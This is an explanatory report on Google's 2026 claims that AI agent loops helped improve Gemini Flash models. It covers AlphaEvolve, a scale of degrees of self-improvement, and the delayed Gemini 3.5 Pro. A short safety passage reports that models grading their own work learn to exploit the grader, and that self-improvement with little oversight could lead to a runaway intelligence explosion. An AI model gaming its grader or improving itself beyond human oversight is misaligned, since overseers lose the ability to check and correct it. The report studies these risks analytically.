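# Google's September 2026 claims about recursive self-improvement and the missing Gemini 3.5 Pro

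## Flash, Pro and the meaning of recursive self-improvement

Google DeepMind, Google's research laboratory, develops the Gemini family of AI models. On 2 September 2026 Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. In its announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, it credited part of the progress to AI agents that had worked in long loops on the model itself. The next day Shao (2026), in Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reported that Google had begun to treat its pace of Flash releases as a sign that it was at the forefront of recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI systems that improve their successors. Shao also reported that Google had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the larger flagship it had promised for June.

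### How Google makes and sells Gemini models

Developers train a model like Gemini in two stages. In pre-training, the first and larger stage, a base model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. For Gemini 3 Pro, the flagship of November 2025, the data included web documents, text, code, images, audio and video, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). A base model knows a great deal but does not reliably do what a user asks, so post-training shapes its skills and behavior. To post-train Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used sample instructions, data on which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

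A new version number doesn't necessarily mean a new round of pre-training. Google DeepMind built Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini 3 Pro (*Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*) and 3.5 Flash on 3 Flash (*Gemini 3.5 Flash* card). 3.7 Flash came from 3.6 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, 2026), and 3.8 Flash came from 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, with a warning that in some domains the model's knowledge stops at January 2025, which is also Gemini 3 Pro's cutoff. This pattern fits an older base model with newer training on top.

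Pro is Google's line of larger, more capable models, and was its flagship line until Gemini 4. Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper. Google also sells an even cheaper Flash-Lite, so Shao is slightly wrong to call Flash models the smallest that Google produces. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* places Flash in the middle of the range. Google aims 3.8 Flash at software engineering and at agents that companies run in large numbers, and presented Gemini 3 Pro as its model for the most complex tasks. People interviewed by the Wall Street Journal said that Flash models take less computing capacity to modify, so several research teams at Google can try different approaches in parallel. Changes to a Pro model tie up more resources.

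Google charges developers by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until 1 January 2027, when both prices double. The Pro model on sale, which Google Cloud lists as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, costs $2 and $12 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and more for longer ones. At these rates, Flash output costs less than a third as much as Pro output in 2026, and a little under two thirds as much from January.

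But customers care about the cost of a finished task, and a model with a lower price per token can cost more per task if it writes more. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that 3.5 Flash cost more than 3.1 Pro to run on the same set of tests. 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash at the same token prices, because it wrote more and took more turns.

### From Good's argument to current usage

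The idea behind RSI is older than the name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and, in a passage that organism.earth reproduces, concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make."

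The last step of Good's argument is weaker than the others. The definition implies that the machine could design a better successor, but not that each new design would arrive sooner than the last or bring as large a gain. Good also did not claim to know what the later designs would look like, writing in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

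The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, in writings on "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with distinguishing recursive self-improvement, which expands a system's capacity to improve, from better performance at a task. For example, a chess program that trains by playing against itself gets better at chess but not at designing chess programs.

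Current definitions apply the idea to a whole research process instead of a single machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines RSI as AI helping its own research and development, which yields better AI systems that then help the research more. In the narrow sense, AI produces better code and designs for the next generation, from training algorithms to chips. The wider sense also includes better data and teams of specialized agents. The "self" refers only to the structure of this process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise stresses that the process need not be one AI rewriting itself, since agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure can form the loop together. Fortune's definition, a model that can "improve and optimize its own code," describes a special case of this process.

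People now use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey from July, found it applied even to a model that revises a draft answer before giving it, which does not change the model. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase spread on social media in 2026 after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published figures on how much AI had sped up its own engineers.

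### Four degrees of self-improvement

Researchers have proposed several scales to bring order to this. One by Duan and colleagues, which *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes, has five levels, from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process itself. Anthropic draws a continuum that starts with people writing all the code and ends with agents that design and train their successors. For the claims about Gemini, four degrees are enough:

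1. A model's outputs serve as training data for its successor. In a common recipe, a model attempts many problems, a checker keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and developers train the next model on those. Google DeepMind lists AI-generated synthetic data among the training material for Gemini 3 Pro, without naming the models that generated it.
2. AI writes code and tunes parts of the training system under human direction. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding tool Claude Code. People still decide what to build and what to keep.
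3. AI agents choose, run and judge research experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, does a limited version of this: it rewrites the code of an AI agent and tests the changes on tasks held back for the purpose. The language model inside the agent stays frozen, so only the software around it improves.
4. The cycle runs with little human input, and each round speeds the next.

All four are called RSI, but only the fourth, the self-reinforcing cycle, matches the classic idea of Good and Yudkowsky. A laboratory can make a lot of progress on the other three and still depend on people for the judgment that determines how fast the work goes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process, and that improving one component need not improve a system's general ability to do research.

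Google's claim rests on agent loops, which can operate at any of the four degrees, depending on what they work on and who makes the decisions. In an agent loop, a model receives a goal, acts by writing code or calling a tool, checks the result, and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of budget. A loop that produces good training examples belongs to degree 1. If an engineer asks for faster training code, the loop belongs to degree 2, and if the agent decides which training experiment to run next, it belongs to degree 3. Many loops don't involve self-improvement at all. For example, Google's announcement also features a wizard game that 3.8 Flash built with a looping instruction, but building it didn't improve any model.

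How much of the research cycle AI performs doesn't determine whether the cycle speeds up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the cycle mathematically, with *x* standing for AI's research capability. The recursive gain *a* measures how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research. The delay *τ* is the time before an improvement comes back as greater research capability, and the hardness *σ* measures how much harder direct progress gets as capability advances. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the productivity of research, but the next improvement takes three times as much research. Each round then takes one and a half times as long as the one before, even though AI contributes more each time. A company that releases models in quick succession may have shortened the delay, but that alone is little evidence about the gain.

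The same paper allows for a nearly closed loop in which people still do a good deal of the work, provided they can check and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. So human involvement does not settle the matter either. A comparison would help. *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a paper on robots, counts a gain as self-improvement only when it is measured against a control lineage. For a commercial model, that would mean training a second version without the loops and measuring the difference.

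### Why researchers want it and safety experts fear it

Recursive self-improvement is attractive because skilled researchers are scarce. If AI could do their work, progress in AI would no longer depend on how many there are. Better AI could then work on everything else. Good opened his 1965 paper with the stronger claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Safety experts worry about the same speed. If models improve themselves with little human input or oversight, Shao explains, an intelligence explosion could quickly produce systems far more intelligent than all of humanity, with dire consequences. Good's remark about the last invention applied only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Less dramatic failures have already appeared in research systems. The July survey found that self-training works when a computer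 can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but degrades otherwise. Models that grade their own work learn to exploit the grader, and automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. Without human oversight, such errors could pass to the next generation of models. Researchers at METR (2026), an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, study RSI to learn whether to expect capabilities to accelerate.

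### What the two benchmarks measure

Two test results come up often in discussion of Gemini 3.8 Flash. One comes from DeepSWE, a test by the company Datacurve that measures whether a coding agent can turn a short request into a working change in an existing codebase. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, the test has 113 original tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. The agent works alone in a sealed environment without internet access. A hand-written program then checks whether the software behaves as it should, regardless of how the agent implemented the change. Each model attempts the full set four times, and the score is the share of scored attempts that pass. Timeouts count as failures.

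The requests are deliberately brief. Shi, who presented the benchmark at an AI Engineer (2026) conference, said they are roughly half as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a comparable test whose prompts average more than 4,500 characters. Google cites *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), which keeps the original tasks but grades the agent's finished code in a clean environment and removes some unreliable tests. A high score is good evidence that an agent can write code to a human request, the skill that degree 2 requires. DeepSWE does not test whether an agent can pick a promising experiment or train a better model.

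The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is broader. It combines many tests into one score, which the firm uses to rank models. Under the weights Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, half the score came from three tests of agents at work: professional tasks (20%), jobs in a computer terminal (16%) and customer service for a bank (14%). The rest covered hard exam questions, science, factual knowledge and long documents. In August the firm replaced some of the AI models that grade the answers, which moved most scores by less than a point.

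That August edition, version 4.1.1, was current when Gemini 3.8 Flash came out, and Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gave the model a score of 59. Two days later, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.2, with harder tasks and more private test sets to prevent gaming. By version 4.3, the two best models scored only 53 because the test had changed again, according to Artificial Analysis. The current edition, 5.0.1, uses nine tests in four equally weighted categories, according to Artificial Analysis' methodology. Scores from different editions are therefore not comparable, and a 59 from early September does not indicate a better model than a 53 from later in the year.

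## What Google had said about self-improving AI before September 2026

In May 2025, more than a year before it announced Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google described Gemini models helping to build Gemini models. This first case is also the best documented, because Google DeepMind published the method, the test and the size of the gain. The later material was mostly forecasts, memos and demonstrations.

### AlphaEvolve

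On 14 May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves a program by trying many changes and building on those that score well. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explained how it works. A person supplies a complete program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it into a prompt, with other versions as inspiration. A Gemini model proposes an edit that lists the lines to remove and the lines to replace them with. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, scores the new program and stores it so that later prompts can include it.

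The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. New programs go through small, easy tests first, and only the promising ones move on to more demanding tests. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so the search doesn't narrow too early to versions of a single idea.

Google used this process on Gemini's own training. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are big grids of numbers. A small program called a kernel cuts each multiplication into tiles that suit the chip. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the hardware, so engineers either ran a new search for every shape or wrote a general rule by hand. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule by timing each candidate on Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), with half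 of a set of matrix shapes that Google had collected from real use. The researchers held back the other half to check that the winning rule also worked on new shapes. A bad rule could slow a multiplication down but couldn't change its result.

The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. It also cut the time engineers needed to optimize a kernel from several months to days. (The public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), has "weeks" instead of months.)

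The difference between 23% and 1% suggests that this kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. Speeding up one part of a large system often has a small effect on the whole. It would take about 70 successive reductions of 1% to cut training time in half, and engineers tend to find the easy ones first. A shorter training run does not by itself produce a better model, although a company can use the freed computing power for more training or more experiments.

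AlphaEvolve's other results at Google were similar. It found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. In another test, it made a kernel for attention, a core part of modern language models, run 32% faster on a model already in use. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming TPU, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledged that Google's chip design software had independently found the same improvement.

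This is degree 2 on the scale of self-improvement, in which AI tunes parts of the training system under human direction. People chose to work on tile sizes and wrote the measure of success, although AlphaEvolve runs and judges thousands of small experiments without help, which resembles degree 3. The method works only where a computer can score the result. Timing a kernel is easy, but deciding whether a new training recipe has produced a generally better model is much harder.

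Still, the paper describes both halves of a feedback cycle. AlphaEvolve did worse on a mathematical task when the researchers restricted it to a single small model, so better Gemini models should make a better AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve also made Gemini cheaper to train. Novikov and colleagues called the gains from this cycle "moderate" and wrote that feeding them into the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. In the terms of the previous section, the recursive gain was small and the delay was long. They also suggested training the next base models on what AlphaEvolve had found, which would add a loop of degree 1.

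A year later, AlphaEvolve had moved from trials into routine use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update of 7 May, lists it as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, described one unusual circuit as an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies." AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory in two days, a job that had taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% from 2025 is still the only measured effect of AlphaEvolve on Gemini's training that Google reported in these publications.

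### Remarks by DeepMind researchers in early 2026

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said in an interview at Davos that Google was looking into models that keep learning "out in the wild" after training. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) treated this as recursive self-improvement. Learning after training could become part of it, but a model that learns a customer's habits has not become better at building models. Hassabis was also describing research Google was exploring, not a working system, so what he described doesn't reach any of the four degrees.

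In *AI is Already Building AI*, a MAD Podcast interview with the investor Matt Turck on 2 April 2026, Google DeepMind researcher Mostafa Dehghani said that developers already rely heavily on the previous generation of models to build new ones. This could mean that old models write training examples for new ones (degree 1) or that they write the training code (degree 2). His statement is weaker evidence than the AlphaEvolve paper because it includes no task or measured gain to examine. The interview also covered obstacles to AI that automates its own research, including evaluation, which limits AlphaEvolve's method too.

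### The coding strike team and Brin's memo

In the same month, The Information's *Google Creates Strike Team to Improve Coding Models* revealed that Google DeepMind had formed a special team of researchers and engineers to improve Gemini's coding. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, were directly involved.

Competition was the immediate reason. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* reported that DeepMind's researchers considered Anthropic's coding tools better than Gemini. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reported that Brin, speaking to hundreds of employees at a town hall in April, urged DeepMind to move faster. Anthropic had just pulled ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google had already been moving researchers'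 time and computing power toward coding since the start of the year.

In an internal memo, which Shao describes based on The Information's report, Brin urged Google to close its gap in agent execution, meaning how well a model carries out a task over many steps. He wanted Google's models to become "primary developers" of code. He also told employees that, in the longer term, better coding was a step toward AI that can improve itself.

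The connection is plausible because researchers test almost every idea in AI by writing code, so a model that writes it well speeds up almost every experiment. The strike team's priorities fit this plan too. Capital Brief reported that Google was putting more emphasis on models that write code for the company's own use, and that this meant training them on Google's own code. Training on the company's internal systems is more useful for a model meant to help build Gemini than for one meant for outside customers.

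But the memo only set a goal. If Google reached it, models would write most of the code while people chose what to build, which is still degree 2. Reaching degree 3 takes research judgment, which means knowing which experiments are worth the computing power and when a good result is a fluke. Better coding helps with that only indirectly. Brin's memo is good evidence that Google's leadership was aiming at self-improvement by April, but it doesn't indicate how far Google had come.

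### The game loop and the forecasts of May 2026

Google first used the phrase "self-improvement loop" in May, in *Gemini 3.5*, its announcement of Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Gemini 3.5* shows two agents developing a game in Antigravity, Google's software for running coding agents. A builder agent worked on the game and a player agent played it, which Google called a "rapid self-improvement loop."

The name is misleading because the game improved from round to round while the model behind the agents stayed the same. The demonstration therefore doesn't reach even degree 1. It does show a skill that real self-improvement would need, since one agent made something and another tested it by using it. Google added that Gemini 3.5 Flash could reliably carry out such multi-step work "under supervision."

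Around the launch, Gemini project leaders Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Oriol Vinyals and Noam Shazeer talked more seriously about self-improvement with their colleague Logan Kilpatrick, who asked them what Google might be announcing a year later. The Transcript Desk published an edited transcript, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Its speaker labels are not entirely reliable (it gives a joke about having twins to Vinyals in one place and to Shazeer in another), so it is safer to attribute the remarks to the group than to individuals.

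According to the transcript, Kavukcuoglu said that the models were already very good at writing code and that the team used them in its research, which plainly describes degree 2 as already happening. He expected that researchers would eventually rely on the models to improve parts of Gemini itself, "at least at the experimental level," and that Google would be on that path within a year. The transcript attributes to Dean a bolder forecast of "significant components of our models being generated by the models themselves," with agents working on self-improvement under researchers' guidance. Kilpatrick suggested that researchers would tell a model to try an idea, instead of asking a colleague to try it and report back the next week, as they do now.

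This would come close to degree 3. An agent would run the experiment and perhaps interpret it, although in Kilpatrick's example a person still comes up with the idea. In May, Gemini's leaders described models improving components of Gemini as something for the coming year. By 2 September, Google was crediting agent loops with refining its models. Either the work had gone faster than the leaders expected, or the September wording referred to something more modest than they had in mind.

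They also talked about two problems that would slow such a loop. The first was evaluation, which Vinyals called incredibly hard, according to the transcript. Test questions leak into training data, and users don't always agree with what a benchmark rewards. An agent that improves a model needs a score to aim for, and if the score is wrong, the agent will improve the wrong thing. The second was the speed of ordinary software. Programmers designed today's tools for people, who work slowly, so a fast agent spends much of its time waiting for the tools. One of the four joked that an agent would spend 29 and a half days of a 30-day task waiting. If that were literally true, an infinitely fast model would shorten the task by less than 2%.

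Google already routinely used one form of self-improvement, distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student" on its outputs. Google had used it to transfer much of each Pro model's ability to Flash, and in the transcript Vinyals says that a new Flash often beats the previous generation's Pro. Distillation belongs to degree 1. It makes smaller models much better, but on its own it mainly transfers abilities the teacher already has, so someone still has to build a better teacher.

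### The robotics loop of August 2026

In August Google described a loop of three agents that helped train a robotics model, according to Shao. This went further than the game, because the loop's product was itself an AI model. Shao doesn't explain how the agents divided the work, which determines the degree. They would be at degree 2 if they wrote or tuned training code for human researchers, and at degree 3 if they decided which training runs to try next.

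Either way, the loop may not have closed. A robotics model controls machines in the physical world, and a better one doesn't obviously help train the next Gemini. For recursive self-improvement, the model that the loop produces has to be good at the work of producing the next one. Shao similarly contrasts the robotics loop with the one behind Gemini 3.8 Flash, where Google said that the agents had refined the Gemini models themselves.

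### Sekhon's case for the spending

Also in August, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told the Agentic AI Summit at the University of California, Berkeley, that RSI was a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the AI industry's spending. Amir Efrati of The Information reported the speech in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. Sekhon had joined Google in April from the investment firm Bridgewater Associates and was previously a professor of statistics at Yale.

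Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $44.9 billion on data centers and other capital projects in a single quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, and expected to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% in the same quarter, but Alphabet had negative free cash flow for the first time, spending about $5.9 billion more than its business brought in.

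Sekhon said that revenues from AI "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far." He warned of an "AI air pocket," in which companies spend the money but the revenue never comes. He called the spending the "biggest scientific bet civilization has ever made," larger than the Apollo program or the Manhattan Project. Railroads may have cost more, he said, but people already knew how to build them.

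RSI would change what a data center is worth. Today a data center earns what customers pay for its models' output. If those models could also do AI research, the same chips would produce better models, which the owner could sell for more or use on harder problems. On that view, spending that looks reckless against this year's revenue could prove worthwhile in a few years.

This argument has problems even if RSI arrives. Several companies are making the same bet, and if they all succeed at about the same time, competition could pass most of the gains on to customers. According to the newsletter issue that carried Efrati's report, OpenAI was already cutting the prices of two models only weeks after releasing them. Later improvements might also need far more computing power than earlier ones, so costs would keep rising along with revenue. And an investor's need for RSI is not evidence that it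 is coming. Sekhon's argument explains why Google would want to be seen as close to self-improvement, which is a reason to read its later claims with some care.

Sekhon said that the industry's current technology does not qualify as RSI and shows only "precursors," such as models that help design parts of other models. He added that this should not shock anyone, because people used steam engines to build the next steam engine. The Next Web took the comparison as support for betting on RSI. In Efrati's fuller account, it sounds more like a reason to stay calm, since using a machine to make its successor is an old practice and steam engines never set off a runaway process.

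Sekhon's "precursors" correspond to degrees 1 and 2. Efrati placed the threshold for true RSI near degree 4 and judged the industry far from reaching it. Sekhon thought it would probably arrive within a couple of years. At the same event, Vinyals and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it might come by 2027 or 2028.

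## Gemini 3.5 Pro's missed dates and the four Flash releases

While Google's leaders talked about models that would help build better models, the company had still not released its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June. Google released its last Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 19 February 2026, according to Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "strongest" coding model yet* (2026). By 3 September, it had gone 196 days without releasing another. Between May and September, it released four Flash models, the last three in about six weeks.

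Most of the detail about the delay comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg, Fortune and the Wall Street Journal. Google confirmed that it was still testing the model and that Gemini's coding needed work, but didn't confirm the sources' explanations for the delay.

### A promise for June

On 19 May, at its I/O developer conference, Google released 3.5 Flash and wrote in the announcement that it looked forward to rolling out 3.5 Pro the next month. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, was firmer at a press briefing before the event. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026) quotes him as saying that Google was using the model internally, that it was "showing great improvements" and would "roll out to everyone next month." He added that Google was still testing and refining it.

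In June, Business Insider reported that Google had moved the release to July. Enterprise DNA, a site that summarized the story, wrote that some business customers already had a limited preview and that Google was making adjustments based on their feedback. By that account, the delay was fairly ordinary and would last only weeks.

Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* summarises a Bloomberg report of 16 July, in which ten current and former employees said Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule because Google was still trying to improve it, particularly at coding. Google had updated Gemini's training data in late June, but the results fell short of expectations. Engineers, researchers and managers worried that OpenAI and Anthropic were pulling ahead.

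The change of training data is the most informative detail in Bloomberg's report, because a company with only bugs left to fix doesn't usually change the data in the month it has promised to release the model. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* inferred that Google had partly reset the model's development between I/O and the missed launch. That is plausible, but the employees' account doesn't show how much of the training Google repeated.

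"Months behind schedule" is harder to reconcile with the public dates, since on 16 July the model was 16 days past the end of June. The phrase makes more sense if the delay is counted from an earlier date. 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's story, noted that many people had expected Google to release 3.5 Pro at the May conference. Google may also have had an earlier internal target.

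Google did not deny or explain the delay. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company was testing 3.5 Pro, "an upgraded Flash model" and other models with partners, that it was "productively engaged" with the US government, and that it was shipping a wide range of models quickly. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% after the report.

### Google's answer to investors

The upgraded Flash model was presumably Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google released five days later, on 21 July. Google wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* that partners were testing 3.5 Pro and that it would make the model broadly available "as soon as it's ready," but gave no new date. It also said it had begun pre-training Gemini 4, in what it called its most ambitious pre-training run so far.

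Alphabet reported its second-quarter results the next day. Investors had grown uneasy about the delay, according to Reuters' *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race* (2026). In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) spent only one sentence of his prepared remarks on 3.5 Pro, saying it was "currently in testing," before discussing Gemini 4.

Analysts from JPMorgan and Barclays then pressed Pichai on the delayed model, according to TNW's *Google is not losing the AI race*. He replied that Google still led on many attributes but needed to improve in others, such as coding and agentic coding. His answer confirmed on the record the weakness that Bloomberg's sources had described, but not that this weakness had delayed 3.5 Pro.

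9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* reported that Pichai also said the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models" and that Google wanted to compete with whatever frontier models existed when Gemini 4 came out. He promised more Flash models in the existing Gemini 3 series, at an almost monthly pace. If Google's leaders believed that only a larger base model could catch Anthropic and OpenAI, they had less reason to keep using scarce computing power on 3.5 Pro, though Pichai did not draw that conclusion himself.

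### Reports that Google had given up on the model

By August, 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). The Fortune article is based on interviews with three current DeepMind employees and one former employee, and gives two of the dates, June and mid-July. Only June was a public commitment, since eWeek found that Google had not announced a new date by mid-July. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that 3.5 Pro was still in testing.

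The day after Nolan's article, *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported a bleaker view from the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis wrote that Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro internally and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. The headline drops the "might." IT之家's summary gives no evidence from inside Google, so the claim is best treated as an informed guess.

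Some outside evidence suggested that a working version of the model existed. IT之家 reported in July that a user saw 3.5 Pro on Arena, a site for trying and comparing models, and ran one drawing test before the model disappeared. The user said it was available for 30 minutes.

According to Shao's 3 September account of a Wall Street Journal report, Google had discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough over Flash. This fits both Google's statements and SemiAnalysis's guess. Google could truthfully say it was testing 3.5 Pro while rejecting one version after another, and an outsider could reasonably conclude that no version would be released. On 3 September, Google's website still listed the model as "coming soon."

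### How four Flash models fit into 106 days

The Flash releases are much easier to date. Google released 3.5 Flash at I/O on 19 May. Pichai's remark on 22 July that Google had announced 3.6 Flash "yesterday" gives 21 July. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) puts 3.7 Flash on Thursday, 13 August, and Google's documentation for developers gives 2 September for 3.8 Flash. The intervals are 63, 23 and 20 days, which add up to Shao's 106. (Counting both the first and the last day would make it 107.)

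| Date in 2026 | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | Basis for the Pro entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Google releases 3.1 Pro | | Public release |
| 19 May | Google promises 3.5 Pro for June | Google releases 3.5 Flash | Google |
| June | Release slips to July | | Business Insider |
| Late June | New training data disappoints | | Employees, through Bloomberg |
| 16 July | Google is months behind schedule but still testing | | Employees, through Bloomberg, for the delay; Google for the testing |
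| 21 July | Partners are testing 3.5 Pro; no new date | Google releases 3.6 Flash | Google |
| 22 July | Pichai tells investors it is "currently in testing" | | Google |
| 11 August | Google may have shelved 3.5 Pro | | SemiAnalysis, through IT之家 |
| 13 August | | Google releases 3.7 Flash | |
| 2 September | | Google releases 3.8 Flash | |
| 3 September | Website still lists 3.5 Pro as "coming soon"; Google has discarded candidates | | Fortune for the website; Wall Street Journal for the candidates |

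The count of four covers only the general-purpose Flash models. It excludes 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Google announced alongside 3.6 Flash, 3.8 Flash Cyber, which came out with 3.8 Flash, and Omni 1.1 Flash, a video model included in Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026). It also excludes 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of 3.5 Flash that Google trained further to find and repair security holes and planned to offer only to governments and trusted partners. Including these models would bring the count to eight, but four is the fairer number for judging how fast one line of models improved, since the others were made for different jobs or buyers.

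Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash were also each based on the version before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists 3.5 Flash as the model's basis. So Google released its improvements to Flash in steps, while customers who wanted a new Pro had to wait for all the improvements at once.

Some of those steps addressed complaints. TNW's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* reports that Freddy Vega, chief executive of the education company Platzi, found 3.5 Flash slower and more expensive than its predecessor and far less capable than competing models, and that his team moved to Anthropic. Rodrigo Davies, a product manager at the design company Figma, praised 3.5 Flash's mix of speed and quality. Google then priced 3.6 Flash lower and cited a test in which it used 17% fewer output tokens. The introductory price of 3.7 Flash was half that of 3.6.

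Google's explanations for the releases changed. It said that 3.6 Flash built on feedback from developers and customers. *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* credited developer feedback and "algorithmic innovations." Google first credited agent loops that refined the models themselves when it released 3.8 Flash. But the wait between releases had already fallen from 63 days to 23 with 3.7 Flash, and it fell by only three more days, to 20, with 3.8 Flash. Google may have used such loops earlier without mentioning them, but by its public account, most of the speedup came before the loops, so the faster pace alone is weak evidence that they work.

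### Why Flash advanced and Pro stalled

Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding. One of them told Nolan that the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while rivals worked on coding and agents. The engineer said Google took months to notice and then had to catch up. Brin's coding effort of April 2026 fits this account, and Google's spokesperson conceded to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and agents.

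This explains well why Gemini as a whole lagged behind its rivals, but less well why Pro and Flash differed, because both lines had the same late start. Flash still got better at coding quickly. By Google's figures, 3.6 Flash completed 49% of DeepSWE tasks and 3.7 Flash completed 65%.

The number of people who had to agree doesn't easily explain the delay either, because Flash had to pass through the same company. Bloomberg's sources said that Google had to consider many layers of interested parties and fit its AI into a huge range of products, including Search, Maps and YouTube. Teams in DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and consumer products all worked on AI, which made coordination harder than at a smaller company. Google was trying to simplify some of this coordination by merging its coding tools under Antigravity, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout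 of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*. Yet 3.5 Flash became the default model in the Gemini app and in Search's AI Mode on the day Google released it, and three more Flash versions still followed by early September.

The cost of experiments explains the difference better. Flash models are cheaper to modify, as the Wall Street Journal's sources said, so Google can try more changes at once. Developers often can't tell in advance which change will help, so they have to train a version with the change and measure the result. Both steps cost more on a larger model.

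Suppose that Google has enough chips to test twelve changes to Flash at once, that testing a change to Pro takes four times as much computing power, and that each change independently has a one in six chance of helping. With Flash, the chance that at least one of the twelve changes helps is 89%. With Pro, Google can test only three changes, and the chance drops to 42%. After several rounds, Flash, the smaller model, will probably have gained many more improvements. The same reasoning applies to agent loops that work by trial and error, so Flash would be the natural place to try them first.

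Google was also short of computing power. Pichai told investors that the company remained "supply constrained" and that its models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute for developers, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Alphabet raised its planned investment for 2026 by about $15 billion, but demand was still growing faster, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger*. TNW reported that Google engineers who tried to use AI in their work often ran into capacity limits because teams were competing for the same computing power. This shortage is a practical obstacle to self-improvement, since a laboratory can't hand much of its research to AI agents without enough chips to run them.

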